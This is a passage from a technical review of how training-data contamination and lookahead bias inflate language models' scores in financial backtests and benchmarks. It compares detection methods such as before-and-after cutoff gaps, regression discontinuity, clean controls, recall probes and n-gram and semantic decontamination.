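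Yan and Tang used 61,290 items of company news from 2014 to 2024. Models rated each as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price, and the researchers compared the ratings with the next day's returns. In the clean test, the previous year's model rated each headline, so the 2018 model rated those from 2019. In the exposed test, the 2024 model rated them all.

The results below are for the instruction-trained version of DatedGPT. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

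| | Clean | Exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in next-day return per standard deviation of the rating | 28.3 basis points | 33.0 basis points |
| Sharpe ratio of the simulated portfolio | 3.20 | 3.65 |

The figure that Yan and Tang emphasise, a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points, measures something different. They split the 2024 model's rating into the clean model's rating, *s*<sup>f</sup>, and the difference between the two, and estimated

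$$r = \alpha + \delta + \beta_1 s^{f} + \beta_2\,(s^{b} - s^{f}) + \varepsilon$$

Here *r* is the next day's return, *s*<sup>b</sup> is the 2024 model's rating, α and δ allow for differences between companies and between days, and ε is what remains unexplained. The estimate of β<sub>2</sub> was 0.47 percentage points. This means that when the clean model rated two headlines neutral but the 2024 model rated one of them good, the stock with the better rating returned 0.47 points more the next day, on average. Multiplying by the standard deviation of the disagreements gives the premium of 26.4 basis points, so the 2024 model's disagreements with the clean model predicted returns. The gain from switching models was 4.7 basis points per standard deviation.

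Some of that gain may come from better general ability rather than information about the future. The 2024 model averaged 41.8% on a set of general benchmarks, compared with 39.4% for the 2013 model, and a model that interprets headlines better should also make better predictions. Yan and Tang consider this explanation unlikely because every DatedGPT vintage trained on about the same amount of text. They also found a premium in Kelly and colleagues' models, but no significant one in ChronoGPT, whose ratings predicted returns only weakly. This fits the results of He and colleagues, who found that the latest ChronoGPT vintage did not trade best in every period and judged the lookahead bias to be modest.

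Chen and colleagues studied models that forecast numbers. Another team had trained five versions on the daily share returns of American companies, each with a separate model for every year-end cutoff. Chen and colleagues used them to forecast the US stock market's average monthly return above the risk-free rate over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, which gives 20 combinations of version and forecast length. For a forecast period starting in 2010, the clean model's training data ended in December 2009, and the three exposed models' data ended in December 2010, 2011 and 2012. All four received the same past returns as input.

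In 18 of the 20 combinations, the exposed models had a larger average squared error than the clean one. The median disadvantage was 5.94% of the error from forecasting the historical average.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether any newer model would have done worse, a control that the DatedGPT experiment lacks. They compared the clean model with one whose training data ended a year earlier. The clean model's extra year of past data reduced the error by 0.72 points on the same scale. Adding one more year, which extended the training data into the forecast period, increased the error by 5.65 points.

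The exposed models did respond to what they had learned. For one of the five versions, moving the cutoff past the forecast date changed the predicted direction of the market in 27.9% of months. Chen and colleagues use some simple algebra to explain why such changes need not help. Let *e* be the clean forecast's error and *D* the change in the forecast when an exposed model replaces the clean one. The reduction in squared error is

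$$e^2 - (e - D)^2 = 2eD - D^2$$

If the clean forecast is 1 point too low, raising it by half a point reduces the squared error by 0.75, and lowering it by half a point increases the squared error by 1.25. If the changes go each way equally often, the squared error grows by 0.25 on average. Changes therefore have to go in the right direction more than half the time to break even. In the US tests, the changes were typically about 27% as large as the clean forecasts' errors, and their direction was almost unrelated to the direction of those errors.

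Both results can be true because the models had different opportunities to use later information. A headline can name a company and an event, which may prompt a language model to recall later text about them, while a series of monthly returns contains no names. The numerical models had also trained on single companies' daily returns, not on the monthly market returns they were forecasting, so they had no memorized answers to reproduce. The patterns they had learned from later years may not have suited earlier markets.

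Neither study tested this explanation, and the results depend on more than the kind of model. When the training data covered companies worldwide, the exposed numerical models beat the clean ones in 12 of the 20 US combinations. Each vintage was a separate training run, so these comparisons show the effect of replacing one model with another and can't isolate the effect of the additional data.

A model trained on data from the test period breaks the rules of a backtest even if the exposure doesn't raise its score. Evaluators have to measure the effect case by case, because they can't subtract one model's inflation from another model's result. For the leading language models, they have no versions trained only on earlier data to compare with. Those models have memorized far more than DatedGPT, so their scores may be inflated by much more than 4.7 basis points.

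### Two decades of simulated trading

FINSABER, the framework that Li and colleagues used to retest FinMem and FinAgent, is a walk-forward test that doesn't retrain the language model. At the start of each year from 2004, it selects shares from the companies then in the S&P 500, including ones that later left the stock exchange. Each trading strategy runs for a year, then the window moves forward a year. Strategies that learn from prices can train on up to two years of earlier data. But FinMem and FinAgent use the same model, GPT-4o mini, throughout, and its training data extend to October 2023. Not retraining the model keeps the test cheap, and the researchers estimate that the main experiments cost about $700 in language model fees.

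The table shows average Sharpe ratios for two of the ways to select shares. ARIMA is a statistical forecasting method that long predates language models.

| | Five random shares | Recent winners |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| ARIMA | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| FinAgent | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| FinMem | −0.25 | 0.03 |

FinAgent earned a higher average return on recent winners than any other strategy, 14.0% a year compared with 9.9% for buying and holding. Its low average Sharpe ratio suggests that a few very successful shares may account for much of that return.

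The original results were fragile even when the test period stayed the same. FinMem reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 for Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023. When Li and colleagues reran the system on the same shares and dates, they got 0.93 with GPT-4o mini and 0.40 with the larger GPT-4o.

Li and colleagues also conclude that the systems are too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. In bear markets, FinMem's average Sharpe ratio was −0.97, compared with −0.28 for buying and holding. But Li and colleagues count a year as a bear market only if the S&P 500 fell by at least 20%. In the two decades they tested, only 2008 qualifies, because the fall in 2022 was just under 20%. The finding about falling markets therefore depends on a single year.

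They acknowledge that GPT-4o mini may have seen some of the test period in training, but argue that this could only have helped the language-model systems, which lost anyway. That is probably right for famous companies and dramatic events. But it isn't certain, because later training made most of Chen and colleagues' forecasts worse, and the distraction effect can make a language model misread news about companies it knows well. A version of GPT-4o mini that hadn't seen the test period might have traded better or worse, and finding out would require retraining it for each of the twenty years.

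## Can scores before and after the training cutoff reveal contamination?

Evaluators who can't retrain a model can still compare its scores on test questions from before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier questions, they suspect contamination. This check is popular because it needs only scores and dates that evaluators already have.

In *Look-Ahead-Bench*, Benhenda (2026) applied the check to trading. Software agents running on different language models managed a portfolio of five large technology shares, including Apple, Nvidia and Tesla, for six months of 2021 and six months of 2024. Holding the shares without trading would have earned about 25% in each period. The table shows how many percentage points above or below that return some of the strategies earned.

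| Strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The DeepSeek and Llama models dropped by 15 to 22 points, while Pitinf-Large, a commercial model with a cutoff of January 2020, did slightly better in 2024. Memory of 2021 probably explains part of the drops, which Benhenda treats as a measure of lookahead bias. But random trades and the rule that buys recent losers also dropped by more than 10 points, and neither relies on memory. With only one period on each side of the cutoff, it can be hard to tell whether a model's score fell because the market changed or because the model had no memory of the later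 period. Benhenda calls the benchmark a proof of concept and recommends testing at least 20 to 30 companies over four or more periods.

### Clean models that fail the check

More companies and periods would reduce the role of luck, but models could still fail the check on questions whose answers should not be in their training data. Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed this in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*.

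Like El Lahib and colleagues, they scored forecasts with the Brier score, a squared error, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster gets the best average score by stating the probability she believes. If an event has a 70% chance, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while exaggerating to 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

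Some questions are harder than others, so Zhang and Stadie compared each model with a crowd. They took 1,646 questions from the archive of ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark that had collected them from prediction markets and forecasting sites. For each question, they subtracted the model's Brier score from the Brier score of the crowd's forecast before the outcome. If the crowd's forecast was 60%, the model's was 70% and the event happened, the result is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. Higher is better, and zero means the model did as well as the crowd.

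For each of five models, they kept only the questions that resolved at least 30 days after the model's stated cutoff, then split them at the median date. Contamination shouldn't cause any difference between the two halves, because both come after the cutoff. Yet GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An evaluator who found the same gap between scores before and after a cutoff would have suspected all four models of contamination.

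The researchers attribute the gaps to the recency effect, which is how performance without contamination changes with a question's distance from the cutoff. A model trained through December 2025 has good information about who is ahead in a January 2026 election. By July that information is out of date, while the crowd has kept reading the news.

The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff, so its questions covered only March to July 2026. Its gap was 0.017, within the range of chance. When Zhang and Stadie tested all five models on those same months, the gaps ranged from 0.001 to 0.017, and none was significant. The length of the test period therefore mattered more than the choice of model.

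They also cite this retest as evidence that the developers' stated cutoffs are accurate, since a model with later training data should have kept its gap. But a model would have kept its gap only if its data extended into the spring of 2026. If GPT-5's training data ran a few months past its stated cutoff of September 2024, its gap would still vanish in a test that starts in March 2026. Some of the original gaps could therefore reflect contamination.

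### Why more questions don't help

The general argument doesn't depend on that experiment. Zhang and Stadie divide a backtest score into skill, which the evaluator wants to measure, the recency effect, and contamination, which they call leakage. The recency effect and contamination both depend on a question's distance from the cutoff, so a comparison of dates measures them together. For questions from before the cutoff,

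$$m = m_0 - L$$

Here *m* is the model's observed average Brier score, *m*<sub>0</sub> is its honest score, which it would have earned from legitimate information alone, and *L* is the inflation. The researchers assume that *L* is never negative before the cutoff and is zero after it, because a model can't have memorised an outcome from after its training data ends. They assume nothing about how *m*<sub>0</sub> changes over time.

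Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones. Several explanations fit:

| Explanation | Honest score before the cutoff | Inflation | Observed score before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency effect only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Contamination only | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Harder early questions and more contamination | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

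The honest score could be anything from 0.15 to 1, the worst possible Brier score. The inflation is the difference between that score and 0.15, so it could be anything from 0 to 0.85. The forecasts, outcomes and dates are identical in every case, so no calculation based on them can tell the cases apart. A million more questions would determine the 0.15 more precisely but would not narrow the range of possible inflation.

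Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out contamination either. On a measure where lower is better, a model that scores 0.20 on both sets of questions might have scored 0.30 on the earlier set without contamination. The 0.10 improvement would then hide the fact that the earlier questions were harder for the model.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu had already shown that, without a further assumption, we can't tell whether a correct answer about the past came from reasoning or memory. Zhang and Stadie add the recency effect and conclude that the before-and-after check is "uninformative". That is too strong as practical advice, because nobody would believe an inflation of 0.85, and an evaluator usually knows something about how uncontaminated performance changes from month to month. But this knowledge has to come from outside the scores, and people normally run the check without stating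 what they assume.

### What a partial memory is worth

A model need not remember an outcome clearly to gain from it. Zhang and Stadie suppose that contamination pulls the forecast part of the way from its honest value towards the outcome:

$$P = (1-w)\,P_{\text{hon}} + w\,Y$$

*P* is the model's forecast, *P*<sub>hon</sub> is the honest forecast, and *Y* is the outcome (1 or 0). The weight *w* is 0 if the model uses no memory of the outcome and 1 if it simply repeats it. Subtracting *Y* from both sides gives

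$$P - Y = (1-w)(P_{\text{hon}} - Y)$$

The Brier score squares this, so the contaminated score is (1 − *w*)² times the honest one. Writing *b*<sub>0</sub> for the honest score on the question, the inflation is what has been saved:

$$b_0 - (1-w)^2 b_0 = b_0\,w(2-w)$$

Suppose the honest forecast is 40% and the event happens, so the honest score is 0.36. If *w* is 0.5, the model's forecast is 70% and its score is 0.09. The inflation is 0.27, which is 75% of the 0.36 that a forecast of 100% would have gained. If *w* were 0.3, the inflation would still be 51% of that maximum. Because the score is the squared error, the first step towards the right answer lowers the score most.

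The formula also shows that inflation is largest when the honest forecast was badly wrong and the model remembers the outcome. If the honest forecast was 90% and the event happened, the honest score was 0.01, and even perfect memory can lower it by at most 0.01. The share of contaminated questions is therefore a poor guide to total inflation.

The formula leaves out memories that push a forecast the wrong way, like the later training that worsened most of Chen and colleagues' market forecasts. It also applies only to the Brier score. Suppose a model taking a pass-or-fail programming test reproduces a memorised solution to a problem with probability *w*, and otherwise solves it with probability *p*<sub>0</sub>. The inflation is then *w*(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>), so halving *w* leaves only half the inflation.

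### Rewritten questions

Scores can also show no drop after the cutoff even when a model has probably seen the earlier material. For *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) collected mathematics and physics papers posted online between May 2023 and June 2025. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from these papers into 1,643 problems, each requiring more than five steps of reasoning. They then tested eight models on problems from before and after each model's cutoff. Training data often include papers of this kind, but accuracy was on average 2.2 percentage points higher after the cutoff.

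They also blanked out words in the abstracts of 400 of the same papers and had three of the models fill them in. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points after the cutoff. On an older collection of abstracts, three other models lost 3.5 to 5.3 points. The drops are small, but they go in the opposite direction from the results on the rewritten problems. Zhang and colleagues also report that the decline on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of dated programming problems, disappeared after a language model rewrote the problems without changing their solutions.

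Rewriting a question probably reduces *w* in the formula, as Zhang and Stadie point out. A model that has memorised an abstract can use it to fill in a missing word, but may not recognise the paper behind a new problem. If so, scores on the rewritten problems were inflated very little even though the papers were in the training data, and the flat scores reflected that accurately. An evaluator would still be wrong to take them as proof that the model had never seen the papers. The before-and-after check therefore can't establish whether the model was exposed to the papers, and without further assumptions it can't measure inflation either.

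### Two remedies

Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to supply the missing information. One is to look for a sudden change in scores at the cutoff, a method economists call regression discontinuity. The model's knowledge of the world goes out of date gradually, but its memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. An evaluator compares questions that resolved shortly before the cutoff with those that resolved shortly after. A sudden drop in performance indicates contamination, provided that performance without memorized outcomes would change smoothly across that date.

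The method needs an accurate cutoff date, and it measures score inflation only near that date. The jump in scores at the cutoff can understate that inflation for two reasons. The training data may lack reports of events from the last weeks before the cutoff. And some outcomes, such as the result of an election with one-sided polls, are almost settled before they are official, so the model can legitimately predict them just after the cutoff.

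To estimate inflation over the whole earlier period, the evaluator would have to extend the trend in uncontaminated scores backwards from the later questions. When Zhang and Stadie tried this on programming problems, their estimated correction for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −0.105 to +0.172, depending on the curve they fitted and how much later data they used.

The other remedy is a clean control, a second model whose training data contain none of the outcomes in the test. The evaluator measures how much each model's score worsens from the earlier questions to the later ones and subtracts the control's change from the tested model's, a method economists call difference in differences. If the tested model worsens by 0.06 and the control by 0.04, the estimated inflation is 0.02.

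The control doesn't have to be as good as the tested model, but its performance without contamination has to change by the same amount over the same period. A very old model is a poor control because its recency effect has mostly faded. GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data end in September 2021, so questions from 2025 and 2026 are both far beyond its knowledge. Subtracting its change in score leaves the tested model's recency effect in the result, where it looks like contamination. Pitinf-Large has a similar weakness as a control in *Look-Ahead-Bench*, since both trading periods came more than a year after its cutoff, while the 2021 period came before the cutoffs of the models it was compared with.

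### A test with planted answers

To test whether the remedies work, Zhang and Stadie contaminated a model themselves. They made two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, and trained both further on the same 95 million tokens of ordinary text. They mixed in news-style documents about forecasting questions that had resolved before an artificial cutoff of April 2026. One copy, the treated twin, was trained on documents that stated the outcomes, while the control twin was trained on the same documents with the outcomes removed, so that both received the same background information.

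The experiment covered 988 questions that the original model didn't already answer confidently and correctly. The researchers randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its documents in the training text. The difference between the twins' Brier scores gave the true inflation, which nobody can observe in a commercial model.

With no copies, the difference was −0.003, indistinguishable from zero. Inflation was about 0.01 with one copy, about 0.04 with 16, and 0.063 with 64. With 64 copies, inflation was 0.010 on the fifth of questions where the control twin forecast best and 0.128 on the fifth where it forecast worst.

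This broadly fits the formula. The researchers estimated *w* from how far the treated twin's forecasts had moved towards the outcomes, then used it to predict the inflation at five levels of difficulty for each of two doses. Seven of the ten predictions fell within the margin of error. The predictions were least accurate on the hardest questions, where the model relied much less on what it had read. At 64 copies, *w* was about 0.5 on the easier questions but only 0.16 on the hardest fifth. An evaluator who applied one value of *w* to all the questions would therefore overestimate the inflation on the hardest ones.

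The jump test also partly worked. Within 90 days of the artificial cutoff, the treated twin's performance dropped by 0.052 and the control twin's by 0.012. A test at a date 120 days earlier found no significant jump. But the average inflation per question was only 0.024, less than half the treated twin's drop.

Part of the difference was an unintended effect of the planted questions. The answer to 83% of them was no, so the treated twin learned to lean towards no on every question. This barely hurt its forecasts on the earlier questions, where fewer than one in five answers were yes, but made them worse on the later questions, where more than a third were. The jump therefore combined a gain before the cutoff with a loss after it. Zhang and Stadie conclude that a jump can reveal contamination, but that its size shouldn't be read as the amount by which contamination inflates the score on a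 typical question.

The simple before-and-after gap was 0.053 for the treated twin and 0.001 for the control twin, so the check distinguished them. But an evaluator of a commercial model has no control twin to compare it with, and a gap of 0.053 is no larger than the gaps of the supposedly clean models in the opening experiment.

The twins had only a short course of extra training, and planted text might have a different effect in pre-training. Zhang and Stadie therefore reanalysed Hubble, a set of models that other researchers had trained from scratch with benchmark questions and answers inserted up to 256 times. In an 8-billion-parameter model, one copy raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40 points. These results support the link between the number of copies and score inflation, but they don't test the methods for separating inflation from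 recency, because the benchmarks contain ordinary knowledge questions without dates.

### Results for commercial and open models

Zhang and Stadie then applied the clean-control method to five models, comparing questions that resolved before and after July 2025. They chose GPT-5 as the control before seeing the results, because its performance on later questions resembled that of Qwen3.5, their main target. GPT-5's stated cutoff comes before all of these questions.

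| Model | Before-and-after gap | Gap minus that of GPT-5 | Smallest inflation the test could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.039 | 0.000 | 0.046 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.024 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.009 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.006 | −0.034 | 0.062 |

All five did better on the earlier questions, but GPT-5 did too, by about 0.04. After the researchers subtracted this difference, no model had a significantly positive gap. When they used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control for Qwen3.5, the estimate rose from 0.020 to 0.055 but still wasn't significant. A rise is expected when the control has too little recency effect.

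These results don't show that the models are uncontaminated. The average inflation in the planted experiment was 0.024, and none of these tests could reliably detect an effect that small. The results for GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were significantly below zero, which suggests that GPT-5 had a larger recency effect than those models and that the subtraction removed too much. The subtraction may have hidden some inflation in the other models too. Qwen3.5's developer gives its cutoff only as 2026, so questions from both before and after July 2025 may be contaminated, and equal inflation in both groups would cancel out.

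A separate test for jumps at the stated cutoffs of DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 also found no significant ones. The test could reliably detect only jumps larger than 0.053 to 0.111, depending on the model. Its controls, MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, had cutoffs in January 2026, so they could have memorised many of the same outcomes as the tested models.

The researchers had a cleaner comparison for GPT-5.5. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1, made before the questions resolved, so those forecasts can't reflect knowledge of the outcomes. GPT-5.5 answered the same questions afterwards, and its advantage over the archived forecasts dropped by 0.078 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124) at its stated cutoff of 1 December 2025.

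This is decent evidence of contamination, but it rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. With MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as controls, the jump was 0.034 and not significant, perhaps because those models had memorised some of the same outcomes. The method also gave a significant jump of 0.030 at 1 April 2026, which is not a cutoff date for GPT-5.5, and jumps of up to 0.048 in size at other such dates. The jump at the real cutoff is larger than all of these.

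The archived forecasts also differed in how long before resolution they were made. Zhang and Stadie repeated the test with forecasts made 10 to 75 days before a question resolved, and the jump rose to 0.108. But this left only 31 questions from before the cutoff, and they chose the range after noticing the imbalance. They describe the result as a "contamination footprint, not an accusation". Given the results with the planted answers, GPT-5.5's inflation on a typical question could be well below 0.078.

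As a further check, the researchers looked for jumps where they already had good reason to expect contamination. On LiveCodeBench, they compared older models with models whose cutoffs came after all the problems. The share of problems solved on the first attempt dropped by 9.0 percentage points at GPT-4o's October 2023 cutoff and by 9.5 points at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant drop at any of the other dates tested. GPT-4o's drop remained significant after they adjusted for the problems' difficulty, but Claude's became borderline.

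The same method was less successful on four newer models. GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2 showed no effect. DeepSeek-V3 had significant jumps in April and May 2024, but not at its stated cutoff in July. GPT-5 appeared to do 11.9 points better after its cutoff, compared with the controls. Contamination wouldn't normally cause that, and Zhang and Stadie conclude that the controls' uncontaminated performance had changed differently from GPT-5's. A similar mismatch in the other direction would have looked like contamination.

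### Asking the model what it remembers

Gao, Jiang and Yan, who asked Llama 3.3 about Amazon's capital spending, instead measure the model's memory separately for each forecast and test whether it forecasts better when it remembers more (*A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, slides, 2026).

They first give the model a company's name and a date, with no news, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown". They call the sum of the probabilities it assigns to "up" and "down" its Lookahead Propensity, or LAP. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when its shares soared after news of a government loan to make drug ingredients, the model gave "up" alone a probability of about 99.99%.

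A confident answer could still be a guess, so Gao and colleagues checked whether the answers predicted actual share returns. The answers predicted returns in the half of cases with the highest LAP, but the researchers found no sign of this in the other half.

The researchers then had the model rate news headlines on the scale that Yan and Tang used, from −1 for bad to +1 for good, and estimated

$$Y = \beta_1\,\hat{\mu} + \beta_2\,\mathrm{LAP} + \beta_3\,(\mathrm{LAP} \times \hat{\mu}) + \varepsilon$$

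*Y* is the next day's return, μ̂ is the model's rating, and ε is the unexplained part of that return. The regression also allows for differences between companies and between days. If β<sub>3</sub> is positive, the ratings predict returns better on days the model has memorized, which suggests that the forecasts rely partly on memorized information.

On 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, β<sub>1</sub> was 0.141 and β<sub>3</sub> was 0.162, both significant. When LAP was 0, next-day returns were 0.14 percentage points higher after headlines rated good than after those rated neutral. When LAP was 1, the difference was 0.30 points. The researchers also had the model predict companies' capital spending from earnings calls. An increase of one standard deviation in LAP strengthened the link between forecast and outcome by about 32% for headlines and 12% for earnings calls.

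Zhang and Stadie's impossibility result doesn't apply to this test. Their theorem covers only forecasts, outcomes, dates and the difficulty of the questions, and the recall question adds a measurement of the model that a backtest doesn't contain. The test also compares remembered cases with unremembered ones, rather than earlier cases with later ones, so it doesn't need to assume that performance without recall would be the same before and after the cutoff.

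But it relies on its own assumption that only memory makes the forecasts more predictive when LAP is high. This may not hold. Average LAP for the headlines peaked at 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic caused large swings in share prices. When prices move more, a correct rating goes with a larger return, so β<sub>3</sub> could be positive even if the model forecast without using memory. Prominent news may also be easier to both remember and interpret.

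A test on data from after the cutoff could normally help to settle this, since prominent news would still be easier to interpret then. But in 2024 the average LAP was almost exactly zero, and it varied so little that there were no high-LAP cases to compare with the rest. The lack of a significant effect that year therefore can't rule out the other explanations.

A low LAP doesn't prove that a forecast is free of contamination, either. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the average LAP fell from 0.88 in 2020 to 0.39 in 2021, 0.18 in 2022 and 0.016 in 2023. Nearly all of that fall came before the model's cutoff in December 2023, although they describe LAP as collapsing at the cutoff. The model's training data may contain less about recent events, or the model may answer "unknown" about days whose news still influences its forecasts.

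The method takes little compute and works on any model that reveals the probabilities of its answers. The researchers treat the share of the memory that reaches the forecast as unknown, and test only whether it is greater than zero. A positive β<sub>3</sub> is therefore a reason to distrust the backtest, but an evaluator can't use it to calculate how much to subtract from the score to correct for contamination.

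## Do purging, embargoes and secret test sets work for benchmarks?

Evaluators can't yet calculate how much contamination has raised a score, so they have good reason to keep test material out of the training data. Quantitative finance has two rules for this, purging and the embargo. Both are meant for cross-validation, a testing method that makes fuller use of a short history than walk-forward testing does.

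### Purging and the embargo in finance

In cross-validation, an analyst divides her data into, say, five blocks. She fits a model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until she has tested on each block once. Medical researchers can safely do this with blood samples from a thousand patients, because one patient's cholesterol reveals little about another's. In *The 7 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail*, the fund manager López de Prado (2017) compares financial data to the same samples after someone in the laboratory has accidentally spilled blood from each tube into the next nine.

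Information spills from the training data into the test because outcomes take time. Suppose a model predicts a share's return over the next five days. The correct answers, or labels, for two neighbouring days have four days of returns in common, and the inputs barely change overnight. If one of these days is in the training data and the other is in the test, the model can do well by repeating the answer it learned for the most similar day, even if the inputs have nothing to do with future returns.

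López de Prado's first remedy is purging, which removes every training example whose label overlaps in time with a test label. Suppose the label for day *t* uses prices from day *t* to day *t* + 5, and the test block is days 101 to 120. The last test label ends on day 125, so the test uses prices from days 101 to 125. The label for day 95 ends on day 100 and is safe, but the label for day 96 ends on day 101 and overlaps with the test. The labels for days 121 to 125 also overlap, because they start no later than day 125. The analyst therefore drops days 96 to 100 and days 121 to 125. The rule is slightly strict, since the labels for days 96 and 101 share only one price.

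The days just after the purged ones may still resemble the test days, because market conditions change gradually. López de Prado therefore removes a further stretch of training data after the test block, which he calls an embargo. With a three-day embargo, the whole division looks like this:

| Days | Use |
|---|---|
| Up to 95 | Training |
| 96–100 | Purged |
| 101–120 | Test |
| 121–125 | Purged |
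| 126–128 | Embargo |
| From 129 | Training |

The test block needs no embargo before it, because training labels that end before day 101 contain only information that was available when the test began.

López de Prado suggests that an embargo of about 1% of the sample is often enough, or three days for a 300-day history. This is only a rule of thumb, because how long market conditions persist doesn't depend on how much history the analyst has.

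Even with purging and an embargo, a model tested on days 101 to 120 has trained on data from day 129 onwards, so it lacks what Chen and colleagues call parameter-time integrity. Purged cross-validation can suggest whether a pattern holds in different periods, but it can't show what an investor could have done at the time.

A combinatorial version holds out several blocks at once. With six blocks, there are 15 ways to choose two for testing, and each block is tested in five of them. The analyst can join these results into five complete simulated histories, whereas walk-forward testing produces one. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) describes a design with ten blocks, eight of them for testing, which gives 45 splits and 36 histories.

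Some of the evidence for this method comes from simulated markets, where researchers know which patterns are real. Arian, Norouzi Mobarekeh and Seco compared several testing methods this way in 2024 and reported that the combinatorial one guarded against overfitting better than walk-forward testing. But the histories it produces are far from independent. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) criticises a related method because it reuses the same blocks across its tests. In the ten-block design, any two splits share at least six test blocks, so the 36 histories contain much less information than 36 separate markets would.

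### Removing test questions from training text

Language model developers use a form of purging called decontamination. They usually search the training data for n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens) that also occur in a test question, and remove the matching documents.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, says that the developers searched all their training data for 8-grams from 208 benchmarks. In the worst-affected part of the data, 0.026% of documents matched. But they removed the matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which they reported results, so anyone who tests the models on one of the other 190 may be using questions still in the training data. The low percentage is not very reassuring, because 16 copies of the test questions raised accuracy by 21 points in the Hubble models that Zhang and Stadie reanalysed.

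Purging is easy in finance because the analyst knows when each label starts and ends, and a short program can find every overlap. Text has no such dates to compare. A search for 8-grams will find a question that somebody copied onto a web page, but it won't match "How far does a car travel in three hours at 50 miles an hour?" with "Driving at 50 mph, what distance would you cover in 3 hours?" It will also miss a German translation, which shares almost no words with the original. Developers could search for shorter n-grams, but they would also remove unrelated documents that contain phrases such as "which of the following".

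In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such near-duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. They counted a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. They converted the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pre-training data into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. They then used a language model to check whether the closest matches for each question were duplicates. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in a set from the programming-contest site CodeForces.

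The researchers then tried standard decontamination methods on the duplicates they had found. The table shows the percentage that each method removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 13-gram overlap, from GPT-3 | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Matching 50 characters, from GPT-4 | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| Olmo 3's procedure | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's procedure | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87 | 0.57 |

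The 76% for CodeForces is less certain than these low removal rates. In a manual check, the judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates, and one such error is enough to make a problem with a hundred candidates appear contaminated. A second model rechecked the flagged pairs, which should have removed some errors. Spiesberger and colleagues consider their figures underestimates, because the judge also missed real duplicates and they searched only a small part of the pre-training data. The MBPP result is more certain, since about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates.

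To measure the effect on scores, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of 250 reasoning problems set in short stories. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, both on those questions and on the other half. In a more realistic experiment, the 10,000 training examples included four duplicates of each question in one half. Three models trained on this mix scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than copies trained on clean data.

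That dose may still be too high for MuSR. The researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data, so they used the rate for MBPP. They also duplicated 125 questions at once, so duplicates made up 5% of the training examples. For Olmo 3, more than half of the gap arose because the clean copy got worse during training.

It is also debatable whether such gains are inflation. One of the MBPP duplicates was a function for flattening nested lists, a common exercise for people learning to program. Training on the duplicates also raised Olmo's score on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%, which looks like real learning. A developer who removed everything equivalent to an MBPP exercise from the training data would lose much of what beginners learn about Python, whereas an analyst can drop ten days of prices and lose little.

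### How GPQA got into a German model

Reworded test questions can also get past decontamination when developers never meant to train on a test. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) disclosed such a case in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, the report on their model Soofi S. They had built a training set of English and German paraphrases of questions from 25 benchmarks, and intended to use only the questions that each benchmark's makers had set aside for training.

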